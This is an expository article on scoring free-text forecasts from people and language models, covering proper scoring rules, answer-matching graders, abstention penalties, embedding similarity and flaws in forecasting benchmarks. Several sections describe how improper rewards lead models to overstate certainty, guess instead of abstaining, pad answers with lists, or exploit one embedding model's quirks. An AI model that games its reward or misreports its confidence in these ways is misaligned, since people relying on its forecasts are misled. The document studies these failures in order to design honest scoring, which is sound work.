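# Eliciting honest free-text forecasts when answers cannot be scored as probabilities

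## Forecasts in words and what an honest score requires

Weather services and volunteers on public forecasting sites usually give their forecasts as probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that the government falls before June. Once the outcome is known, a formula scores the stated probability against what happened. Statisticians have studied such formulas since 1950, and they know which ones reward forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe.

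Many forecasts are free-text, meaning they are given in words with no fixed list of possible outcomes. For example, an analyst might name the next head of government, or a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) might write three pages on how a border dispute may unfold. A free-text forecast can include reasons and possibilities that a percentage leaves out, but the standard scoring formulas cannot be applied to it because they require probabilities. If a substitute scoring method is chosen carelessly, the text that scores highest may not be what the forecaster believes.

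### From a single name to a long report

The simplest free-text forecast is a short answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions for training language models to forecast. One sample question from their pipeline is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The recorded answer is Yulia Svyrydenko, and her name alone is a complete short answer.

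A forecaster can give a short answer with the probability that it is right, as in "Svyrydenko, 60%". Chandak and colleagues ask their models for their best guess in this form.

Long reports and scenarios mix predictions with evidence and argument. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes AI agents that search the web for material on a question and then often lapse into "narrative aggregation", assembling a story from whatever they found. The paper proposes a report with a fixed structure, which starts with a base probability from an explicit model and then adjusts it for the particular situation. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on predicting when AI will match people across the board, suggests that scenarios and even science fiction may be especially useful for thinking about sharp breaks from trend. Its evidence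 is a few famous successful predictions, such as cyberspace and ubiquitous social media. It doesn't count the fictional futures that never arrived, which nobody can do without a way to score narratives.

### Why the usual scores do not fit

A standard accuracy score takes a complete list of outcomes and their probabilities, which must add up to one. Free text doesn't fit this format in several ways.

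Often nobody can list all the possible answers. For example, Chandak and colleagues ask in which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% by September 2025. They chose such questions because much of the value of foresight lies in naming a possibility that others had not thought of. A forecaster who gives one company a 20% probability leaves the other 80% unassigned, and one who only names a company assigns no probabilities.

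Free-text answers are also hard to score because the same answer can be worded in different ways, as with "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton." Somebody has to decide which texts count as equal before a meaning can be given a probability. Standard fine-tuning skips this step by scoring a language model directly on the probability it assigns to each string of words. But Wu and Hartline (2024) point out in *Elicitation GPT* that this scores sequences of words and not what they mean. "I don't know" can score lower than a wrong answer just because the phrase is rare in the training data.

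A long text also contains many claims. A scenario might predict that candidate A will take office, form a coalition with a small party, lose a budget vote and call an early election. These four yes-or-no claims have 16 possible combinations of results, and ten claims would have 1,024. The scenario describes only one combination. If A takes office and governs alone for four years, the scenario was right about A taking office, but no scoring formula for listed outcomes can determine how much credit it should get.

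Researchers have mostly avoided long-form forecasts. Chandak and colleagues set them aside because "it is unclear how to grade these". *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys only AI forecasting systems that output a point prediction, a category, a probability or a full distribution, and excludes "non-scorable narrative commentary". That boundary is reasonable for a survey meant to compare systems by results, but it also means that the kind of forecast some people recommend for the most surprising futures has almost no record of accuracy.

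### Belief, report, outcome and score

Standard scores reward a forecaster for reporting what she believes, even though nobody else can observe her belief. Suppose a country is about to choose its next prime minister, and a forecaster thinks that A will get the job with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. Those three numbers are her belief. Her report is what she submits, which may differ from her belief, and it is honest if the two match. The outcome is the person who takes office. The scoring rule is a formula that computes a number, the score, from the report and the outcome. The formula doesn't include the belief, because only the forecaster knows it.

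An honest report can still be a bad forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to predict events, separates an information gap from a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between what all the day's documents would support and what the agent found in its own search. The reporting gap is the difference between the probability that the agent's evidence supports and the one it submits. More searching can close the information gap, but only the reporting gap concerns honesty. Even the reporting gap is an imperfect measure of honesty, because *AlphaBet* compares the submitted probability with the evidence rather than with the agent's private opinion, so bad reasoning also widens the gap.

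*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions. A forecaster with belief p reports x and receives the score S(x, j) when outcome j happens. Her expected score is the average of S(x, j) over the outcomes, weighted by p. The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected score than the honest report, x = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. It is improper if, for some p, a dishonest report has a higher expected score than the honest one. A rule that gives every report a score of zero is proper but useless, because it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the honest report.

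The two best-known strictly proper rules are these, with higher scores better:

- Brier score: S(x, j) = −(1 − xⱼ)² − the sum of xₖ² over all the other outcomes k
- Log score: S(x, j) = ln xⱼ

According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. John McCarthy stated the general condition for such a rule in 1956. Many recent papers flip the signs and treat scores as penalties, which makes no substantive difference.

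For the prime minister example the algebra is short. If the forecaster reports (a, b, c), her expected Brier score is

2(0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c) − (a² + b² + c²) − 1.

Completing the square turns this into

−0.62 − [(a − 0.5)² + (b − 0.3)² + (c − 0.2)²].

The bracket is the squared distance between report and belief. It is zero for the honest report and positive for any other, so the honest report scores −0.62 and any other report scores lower, whether it overstates or understates A's chances.

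Replacing the Brier score with the probability the forecaster gave to the person who won would reward her for exaggerating. Her expected score would be 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c. Each hundredth she moves from B to A adds 0.002, and each hundredth from C to A adds 0.003, so she does best by putting A at 100%. She expects 0.38 from an honest forecast and 0.50 from claiming certainty. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the same point with a weather forecaster who believes in sun at 70%, cloud at 20% and rain at 10%. She expects 0.54 from reporting those beliefs and 0.70 from saying that sun is certain. The rule is dangerous because it sounds as sensible as the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery, who discuss it for continuous quantities under the name of the linear score, note its "intuitive appeal".

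The table gives the expected scores of four reports by the forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last column uses the zero-one rule, which gives a score of 1 if the outcome with the highest reported probability happens and 0 if it does not. Outcomes tied for the highest probability share the score of 1.

| Report for A, B, C | Brier | Log | Raw probability | Zero-one |
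|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | −0.62 | −1.03 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.68 | −1.12 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −0.67 | −1.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −1.00 | −∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These are averages, so a dishonest forecaster can still score higher on a single election. If A takes office, the forecaster who claimed certainty gets a Brier score of 0 and the honest one gets −0.38. Propriety guarantees only that, given her beliefs before the result, the honest forecaster could not have expected a better score from any other forecast.

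Free text makes the minus infinity in the log column more likely, because on an open question it is not unusual for the outcome to be one the forecaster never mentioned. The log score depends only on the probability given to what actually happened, so it can be computed without knowing the forecaster's probabilities for the other outcomes. But if an outsider, D, becomes prime minister, a forecaster whose list stopped at C gave D a probability of zero, and her log score is minus infinity. The Brier score stays finite in that case, but computing it requires the probabilities for the whole list.

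### Honest about one thing, silent about the rest

A forecaster who writes only "A" has not given a distribution, but she may still have honestly reported the mode of her belief, which is the outcome she thinks most likely. In the zero-one column, all three reports that put A on top earn 0.50, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. It elicits only the mode. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) describes the usual labelling job for online workers as eliciting the mode of a worker's belief, because it asks her to pick the option she thinks most likely to be correct.

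Other features of a belief have their own scores. If the question asks for a number, such as the seats a party will win, scoring the answer by minus its squared error makes the mean of the belief the best report. Statisticians call a feature elicitable if some score makes its true value the only best answer. Means and medians are elicitable. The variance, which measures how spread out a belief is, is not, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that it can be computed by asking separately for the mean and for the mean of the square. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the mode among the features that are not elicitable in general. The problem arises with continuous quantities, and for a short list of options such as A, B and C, the zero-one rule elicits it.

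An honest report of a mode can omit information that matters to the reader. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.5 and someone who gives it 0.95 both truthfully report their mode by writing "A". A person deciding whether to prepare for a government under B would want to know which forecaster wrote the answer. Reporting a mean can also omit important information. A forecaster who gives even odds to 100 seats and 200 seats reports 150, and so does one who is certain of 150, although the first thinks 150 will not happen.

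### How a score acts on people and on models

A scoring rule changes what people write only if they care about their score. They have reason to care when scores are used to reward forecasters or rank competing methods, two uses that Gneiting and Raftery mention. Reputation can also matter when no money is involved. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two public forecasting platforms score their users, Good Judgment Open with the Brier score and Metaculus with the log score.

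How an organiser adjusts the scores afterwards can also affect the incentive to be honest. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves that incentive intact, but other adjustments may not. Meteorologists like to report skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average so that a simple reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

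A score can shape an AI model even if the model has no interest in money or standing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and an update makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B this way. The model produced eight forecasts for each yes-or-no question, and the program made those that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

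Suppose a developer ran that procedure on questions like the prime minister one, but rewarded each answer with the raw probability it gave the winner. Four of the eight answers give the honest 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other four claim certainty in A. Over many such questions, the honest answers average 0.38, the certain ones 0.50, and the group 0.44. The certain answers beat the group average by 0.06, so training reinforces them, and the model learns to claim certainty without needing any plan to deceive. A reward that ignores stated confidence altogether can also do harm. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding correctness alone hurt calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predictions come true.

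Choosing among finished models creates the same pressure without any training. If a developer tests twenty versions and keeps the one with the best score, an improper score favours whichever version misreports in the direction that scores better. A proper score removes that bias, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

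Turtel and colleagues found something similar in training. They compared five strictly proper rules, including the Brier and log scores, using the same starting model, 7,076 training questions and 200 training steps for each. The honest report is the best one under all five rules. On 965 new questions, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.110 before training. It fell to 0.043 under the log score and 0.057 under the Brier score, but only to 0.095 under a rule that concentrates on probabilities near one half. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small difference between log and Brier could be luck. The larger difference between those two and the third result is harder to attribute to luck. It is also consistent with the theory, since strict propriety determines which report is best but not how close a limited amount of training will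 bring a model to it.

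## One answer graded by match or similarity to the outcome

The simplest way to score a worded forecast is to give it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the zero-one rule applied to text instead of a list of probabilities. An answer's expected score is the probability that it is right, so the forecaster in the prime minister example expects 0.5 from writing "A", her mode, 0.3 from "B" and 0.2 from "C".

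It gives her no reason to admit doubt, though. "I don't know" earns 0 whatever happens, so any guess with some chance of being right beats it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds whatever the forecaster believes, and they compare language models to students who bluff in written exams. Hedging doesn't change the score either, so she gains nothing by adding "probably" to an answer she is only 20% sure of.

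Language models tend to word guesses as if they were knowledge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a reader who relied on hedges to separate right answers from wrong ones would do only slightly better than chance. These figures are consistent with the incentive, but they don't prove that scoring caused the habit, because models could also pick up a confident tone from the text they learn from.

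Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, the question sets developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades answers against a rubric and could still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Developers who want to top these rankings therefore have reason to prefer a model that always guesses.

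### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to score as follows:

- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

If the forecaster thinks her best answer is right with probability p, her expected score from giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so she should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. Under the formula, a wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper's text gives 2 for 0.75, which is correct for a threshold of two thirds.) With t at 0.75, the forecaster who gives A a chance of 0.5 expects −1 from writing "A", so she should say that she doesn't know.

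Exam boards have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues mention India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. They add that the instructions for each question should state the threshold. If test-takers don't know the penalty, cautious and bold answering can both be sensible, and the ranking of models depends on which penalty the examiner happened to pick.

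The reader still learns only whether the forecaster's confidence is above or below the threshold t. With t at 0.5, an answer held with 55% confidence looks the same as one held with 95%. Asking again at other thresholds would narrow the range, but asking for the probability itself is easier, though it needs its own scoring rule.

Choosing t is also harder for forecasts than for exam questions, because the answer a forecaster thinks most likely often has a chance well below one half. In *FutureSim*, which replays the news of January to March 2026 and asks AI agents what happens next, the best agent was right 25% of the time. An agent that answered every question at that accuracy would average −0.5 under a threshold of 0.5, which is worse than not answering. Yet when there are twenty candidates for an appointment, naming a favourite with a 30% chance may be the most useful forecast anyone can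 give. A threshold of 0.5 would discourage that answer, while a threshold of 0.1, with a penalty of one ninth of a point, would make it worth giving.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested how a penalty affects a model in training. Their three-level reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scheme above with t at 0.5. They compared it with a two-level reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. As in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, training reinforces the answers that beat their group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score −1 under the two-level reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Under the three-level reward, the abstentions score above average, so training reinforces them. When the group also contains a right answer, that answer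 scores higher than an abstention under both rewards.

The table shows results for the language model Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The model could consult retrieved documents, and it abstained on every question not counted as right or wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
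| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The last column, which Wei and colleagues call truthfulness, is the average of the three-level reward, so it favours the model trained on that reward. The other columns are more informative. Compared with the two-level reward, the penalty halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than four points. When the model did answer, it was right 74% of the time, against 60% for the model that almost never abstained. A test that counted only right answers would still rank the guessing model first, which is the kind of ranking Kalai and colleagues complain about. The questions already had answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model can recognise a weak forecast.

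### Deciding that two texts mean the same

All of these rules depend on somebody being able to tell whether an answer is right. Answer matching does this for names and short phrases, as in Chandak and colleagues' question about the Ukrainian prime minister. The language model that writes the question also sets a deadline, a source that settles the matter (the parliament's official announcement) and the form of an acceptable answer (the person's full name as announced). It takes the recorded answer, usually one to three words long, from a news article. The forecaster submits a name, and another language model decides whether it means the same thing as the recorded answer, which it can do without knowing any Ukrainian politics.

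Chandak and colleagues used a small grading model during training and a larger one for the final tests. The two agreed on about 97% of responses, and a manual check found the grades accurate in at least 95% of cases. The manual check is better evidence of accuracy, since two models can make the same mistake. Using different graders was still sensible, because if the forecasting model learns to exploit a quirk of the training grader, that may not work on the larger one.

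Simpler graders make more mistakes. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared automatic grades with human judgments on questions of general knowledge. In their pilot, exact matching of the text rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any text that contains the recorded answer cut the wrongful rejections to 19 and let in two wrong answers. Their larger test, on answers from chatbots and other question-answering systems, gave these error rates:

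| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Word overlap | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Contains the recorded answer | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model, right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

FactForm is Feng and colleagues' own grader, which looks up evidence when an answer doesn't match the recorded one. The error rates are higher than the 5% at most in Chandak and colleagues' check, but the tasks differ. The human judges in this study assessed whether an answer was factually correct, so a grader could be counted as wrong because the recorded list was incomplete or out of date. A well-written forecasting question has one recorded outcome and a prescribed format, so answers to it are easier to grade.

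Grading errors don't necessarily spoil the incentive. Suppose a grader rejects a right answer with probability m and accepts a wrong one with probability f. The expected score of an answer with probability p is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − m − f).

As long as m and f are the same for every answer and add up to less than one, a higher p still means a higher score, and the mode remains the best answer. This can fail when the error rates differ between answers. Suppose newspapers spell A's name in several ways, so exact matching misses "A" 42% of the time when A wins, while B's name is always matched correctly. The expected score is then 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29 for "A" and 0.30 for "B", so the forecaster expects a higher score from naming B, even though she thinks B is less likely to win.

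### Vague answers and lists

A forecaster can also raise her chance of being right by giving a vaguer answer. Suppose that A and B belong to the governing party and C to the opposition. "A" is true with probability 0.5, "someone from the governing party" with probability 0.8, and "a politician" is practically certain. A broader phrase is always at least as likely to be true as a name it covers, because it is true whenever the name is. If the grader checks only whether an answer turned out to be true, the vaguest answer has the best chance of a good grade.

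A grader that asks whether the answer means the same as the recorded name will reject "someone from the governing party", but partial credit can make that vaguer answer the better choice again. FactForm starts from a score of 0.85 for an answer that is coarser than the recorded one, when its evidence doesn't settle the matter. That is reasonable for trivia answers by systems that have never seen the scale. But if a forecasting contest gave 0.85 for a true but coarser answer, a forecaster who gave the party an 80% chance and A a 50% chance would expect 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 from naming the party and 0.5 from naming A.

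Lists work in much the same way. "A, or failing that B" includes the winner with probability 0.8, and "A, B or C" always does. A grader that searches the text for the recorded name will accept either list if it contains that name, and so will a language model with permissive instructions. In *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026) have their model write ten hypotheses per question and tell the grading model to answer "true" if the predictions contain at least one recorded outcome. That instruction suits their aim of testing whether a set of hypotheses covers what happened, but it would reward padding if used to grade a single forecast.

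A small fixed score for lists does not reliably deter forecasters from submitting them. FactForm's starting score for an answer with several candidates is 0.25. That is low enough to deter the prime minister forecaster, who expects 0.5 from naming A. But on a question where her favourite has only a 20% chance, she would expect a higher score from a list.

The usual remedies are stricter rules about the form of the answer. The question specifies the level of detail required, as Chandak and colleagues do by asking for a full name. It allows only one answer, and the grader gives zero to any response that hedges between candidates. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes such a rule in the FutureWorld benchmark, where an agent that selects both options of a two-way question scores 0. If the grader enforces all these rules, the forecaster's best answer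 is again her mode, at the specified level of detail.

The level of detail a question asks for affects what the reader learns. A forecaster might give 0.4 to an opposition candidate and 0.3 to each of two candidates from the governing party. Her honest answer is the opposition candidate if the question asks for a name, but the governing party, at 0.6, if it asks for a party. A reader who saw only the name could wrongly conclude that she expects the opposition to govern. The question writer therefore has to decide in advance whether the name or the party matters more.

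Rejecting hedged answers also has a drawback, because it stops honest forecasters from expressing doubt in their answers. It makes most sense when they can express that doubt elsewhere, such as in a separate probability box.

### Credit for being close

Requiring an exact match is often too strict for a sentence or a paragraph, because few forecasters would predict an event in all its details. It seems fair to give more credit to a text that comes close, but that requires a way to measure closeness.

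One old measure counts the words that the forecast and the recorded outcome share. The version known as F1 doubles that count and divides it by the total number of words in the two texts. If the outcome is "The central bank will raise rates", the forecast "The central bank will not raise rates" contradicts it but shares six words with it and scores 12/13, or 0.92. "The central bank increases borrowing costs" means the same as the outcome but scores only 0.5. Guan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEP*, rejected word-overlap measures for their open-ended forecasting questions because they wanted to grade meaning.

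Word overlap also rewards hedges that aren't grammatical sentences. When the outcome is equally likely to be "rates rise" or "rates fall", the answer "rates rise" earns 1 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.75. The answer "rates fall" has the same average. The answer "rates rise fall" earns 0.8 either way, so it has the highest expected score of the three.

Embeddings are meant to handle paraphrase. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get nearby vectors. A scorer can then penalise a forecast by the squared distance between its vector and that of the recorded outcome.

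Say that the forecaster gives probability pⱼ to outcome j, whose vector is vⱼ, and that her own text has the vector x. Write m for the average of the outcome vectors, weighted by her probabilities. Her expected penalty is

Σ pⱼ|x − vⱼ|² = |x − m|² + Σ pⱼ|vⱼ − m|².

Only the first term depends on what she writes, so her best choice is the text whose vector is nearest to m. Squared error likewise made the mean the best report for the number of seats. In a sense the score is proper, because it elicits the average vector of her beliefs. But the average vector isn't what we wanted to elicit, and the text nearest to it may describe something she is sure won't happen, or nothing in particular.

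A made-up two-coordinate embedding shows how this goes wrong. The first coordinate stands for the topic, a coalition government, and the second for what happens to it. "The coalition survives" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), "the coalition collapses" has (0.8, −0.6), and "the coalition faces a decisive week" has (1, 0). If survival and collapse are equally likely, the average is (0.8, 0), which is much closer to the text about the decisive week than to either of the others. That text has an expected penalty of 0.40. Predicting survival has an expected penalty of 0.72, because the penalty is 0 half the time and 1.44 the other half.

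The empty sentence has a lower expected penalty even when the forecaster leans clearly to one side. If she thinks survival is 70% likely, predicting it carries an expected penalty of 0.43, compared with 0.40 for the empty sentence. She has to be about 72% sure before the plain prediction scores better. The exact figure depends on the invented coordinates, but opposite outcomes share a topic, so a text that sticks to the topic will be fairly close to both.

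Many systems instead use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. When all vectors have length one, as in this example, squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine, so the same text scores best under both measures. The problem would remain with a better embedding model, because it comes from asking for a single text and rewarding it for being close on average. Scoring several sampled answers together can make a similarity score proper.

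### What the forecasting benchmarks reward

Chandak and colleagues (a conference version of their paper appeared in 2026 as *Curating the Future*) grade their questions almost purely by answer matching. Most of the answers are names and places, and the filter removes numeric ones. Other benchmarks for open-ended forecasting give more partial credit.

*FutureX* is a live benchmark with new questions every week about future events. It has four levels of difficulty. The two easier levels are multiple choice, and the two harder ones, which make up 70% of the overall score, list no options. At the harder levels, agents predict rankings and numbers rather than writing scenarios. For example, they predict the ten highest-grossing films on a given day, or the value of share purchases through the trading link between Shanghai and Hong Kong.

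A ranking earns 1 if every item is in the right place. Otherwise, it earns 0.8 times the share of the correct items it includes, in any order. The expected score is 0.8 times the average probability that a listed item belongs in the ranking, plus 0.2 times the probability that the whole ranking is right. For a top ten, the second term is usually tiny. An agent does best by picking the items most likely to appear and has almost no reason to think about their order, although the order is part of the question.

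For a number, the score is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared standard deviation of the past seven days' values, with a minimum of zero. This minimum can make the mean a poor report. Suppose an index will be either 100 or 110, with equal chances, and the standard deviation is 3. The mean, 105, is more than one standard deviation from both values, so it always scores 0, while 100 has an expected score of 0.5. FutureWorld uses a similar formula but divides the error by three standard deviations. If its standard deviation is also 3, 105 scores 0.69 whichever value occurs and 100 still averages 0.5, so a forecaster with the same belief does better reporting 105.

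FutureX was still running in this form in September 2026, when the agents in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) took part in three weekly rounds. That paper is about forecasting probabilities, and its main comparison leaves out the two open-ended levels. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), the organisers also publish an eight-week ranking that combines each agent's weekly results into one rating.

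OpenEP comes closer to free text. Guan and colleagues collected 983 questions in the summer of 2024 about how current events would develop, what effects they would have and how people would respond. A language model grades most of the answers. An answer gets full marks for accuracy if it correctly predicts at least one aspect of what happened, and its completeness score is the share of the actual aspects that it predicted. Neither measure penalizes failed predictions, so a forecaster can expect a higher score on both by making more predictions. Ten independent predictions with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one hit. The grader also gives marks for relevance, specificity and reasonableness, which may restrain a forecaster who rambles, but it scores these by overall judgment.

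One OpenEP question, which Chang and colleagues reprint, asks what key developments to expect in the dialogue between Viktor Orbán and Vladimir Putin about Ukraine in July 2024. One of the three recorded outcomes is that Orbán met Putin, but the background supplied with the question already said that he was about to. A forecaster could therefore earn full marks for accuracy by repeating the background. One of Chang and colleagues' own models, trained partly on similarity to recorded outcomes, produced ten hypotheses, and at least three of them restate the background, including one that Hungary takes over the presidency of the EU Council.

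Chang and colleagues used 90 OpenEP questions and part of OpenForecast, a larger 2025 collection in which a question can have several valid answers. They count a hypothesis as a hit if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of any recorded outcome is above 0.8. In a single round of ten hypotheses, their main model got at least one hit on 17.6% of the OpenForecast test questions, but the figure was 47.8% with a cut-off of 0.7 and 2.7% with a cut-off of 0.9. None of these figures is the share of questions the model got right, so Chang and colleagues also had a language model check whether the answers were correct.

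Rewarding similarity alone raised the hit rate on two datasets but lowered the share of questions with a correct hypothesis on one of them. Chang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on OpenForecast questions and rewarded it for the average similarity between its hypotheses and the recorded outcomes. On new OpenForecast questions, the hit rate rose from 7.0% to 17.6% and the share with a correct hypothesis rose from 6.0% to 11.8%. On OpenEP, which the model had not trained on, the hit rate rose from 4.9% to 19.7%, but the share with a correct hypothesis fell from 15.0% to 5.5%.

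Part of that drop came before the similarity reward was applied. Chang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 example answers, and this step alone lowered correctness on OpenEP to 5.0%. The similarity reward then tripled the hit rate and barely changed correctness. With a second small model, Llama 3.2 3B, correctness fell further during the similarity training, from 6.8% to 2.9%.

The models' texts also became harder to read after training. Chang and colleagues describe them as "semantically repetitive and linguistically broken", and over sixteen rounds fewer than 1% of the hypotheses were both relevant and distinct from earlier ones, down from about 5% before training. When they rescored the Qwen model's OpenEP answers with a different embedding model, the hit rate fell with training, from 35.1% to 26.7%. With a third embedding model, it rose from 0.5% to 6.9%. At least some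 of the original gain seems to have come from phrases that scored well under one particular embedding model.

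## One answer with a stated probability, and lists of answers

A forecaster who writes "A, 50%" tells the reader more than one who writes "A", and her forecast looks easy to score. Answer matching settles whether A is right. What remains is a yes-or-no event with a probability attached, and the Brier score handles those well. If q is the stated probability, the obvious rule is:

- right answer: −(1 − q)²
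- wrong answer: −q²

Call this the confidence-only rule, because it grades the confidence and gives no credit for the answer itself. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

For any given answer, the best q is p, so the rule is strictly proper for the probability and the forecaster should state her true confidence. But she also chooses the answer, which affects the last term, and the rule does not encourage her to choose the most likely one. With honest probabilities, the prime minister forecaster expects −0.25 from "A, 50%", −0.21 from "B, 30%" and −0.16 from "C, 20%", so she does best of the three by naming the least likely candidate. She does better still by giving an answer she knows cannot be right, such as "a teapot, 0%", which is also an honest probability and is certain to score 0, the best possible score.

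People at a forecasting meetup ran into this problem when they used Brier scores on open questions. A player who was 50% sure of an answer scored better by writing "don't know", or a made-up word, with a probability of 0.0001. The group improvised a replacement that added the stated probability to a player's score for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one. They rightly doubted that this rule was proper. If a player believes her answer has probability p of being right and states probability q, her expected score is q(2p − 1), so she should state 100% when p is above 50% and 0% when it is below.

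The exercise's designer preferred to keep two scores, one for calibration and one for right answers. People would then not be impressed by a player who had superb calibration but no right answers. This works when people look at both scores, but a program that trains a model or ranks forecasters needs a single score.

The designer also suggested multiple-choice questions. These rule out the teapot, but the fault remains if the forecaster still submits one option with a confidence. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 345 resolved questions, 46 of them multiple-choice, and shows them only evidence from before a simulated forecast date. On the multiple-choice questions, the agent's penalty is (1 − c)² if the option it selected is right and c² if it is wrong, where c is its confidence. This is the confidence-only rule with the signs reversed. An agent could pick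 the option it thinks least likely, give it a confidence near zero and get almost no penalty. The log score reported for these questions has the same fault. The 238 yes-or-no questions avoid it because the agent always gives a probability for "yes", whichever way it leans.

There is little reason to suspect that any agent in the study exploited this, because the headline measure for outcomes is accuracy, and picking unlikely options would lower it. But the rule also distorts comparisons between agents that always select the option they think most likely. On a question with four options, an agent that knows nothing selects one at 25% and expects a penalty of 0.19. If research raises its probability for one option to 50%, its expected penalty rises to 0.25, even though it now knows more. The full Brier score, computed from probabilities for all four options, would improve.

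### Paying for the right answer

The repair is to add one point when the answer is right:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

The expected score is now

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Under this repaired Brier rule, whichever answer the forecaster names, her expected score is still highest when the stated probability q equals her own probability p, and that score is p². Since p² grows with p, she should name the answer she thinks most likely, the mode of her belief. She expects 0.25 from "A, 50%", 0.09 from "B, 30%", 0.04 from "C, 20%" and 0 from the teapot.

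Chandak and colleagues derive the rule from the full Brier score by assuming that the forecaster gives zero probability to every answer she doesn't name. If her answer is wrong, she has given the true outcome a probability of zero, so she loses one point in addition to q². Adding 1 to every score then gives the repaired rule. The confidence-only rule leaves out the one-point penalty, so a wrong answer at 0% receives no penalty.

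They concede in a footnote that the assumption is strictly false, since a forecaster who says "A, 50%" usually has other names in mind. Ignoring those names doesn't change the best probability to state for A, because the Brier score has a separate squared term for each probability.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reached the same formula by starting with the reward usually used to train language models to reason before answering, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracting the Brier penalty. They prove that, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true probability of being right. They also prove that, among answers with honest confidences, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

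Their proof also shows how large the bonus for a right answer has to be. Suppose the forecaster switches to an answer that is slightly more likely to be right. When the switch turns a wrong result into a right one, she gains the bonus, but her penalty also changes. If her stated probability is close to 0, the penalty rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so with a bonus below 1 the switch can lower her expected score. With a bonus of 0.5, for example, "B, 30%" has an expected score of 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06, which is worse than the 0 she would get by answering "teapot" with a probability of 0%.

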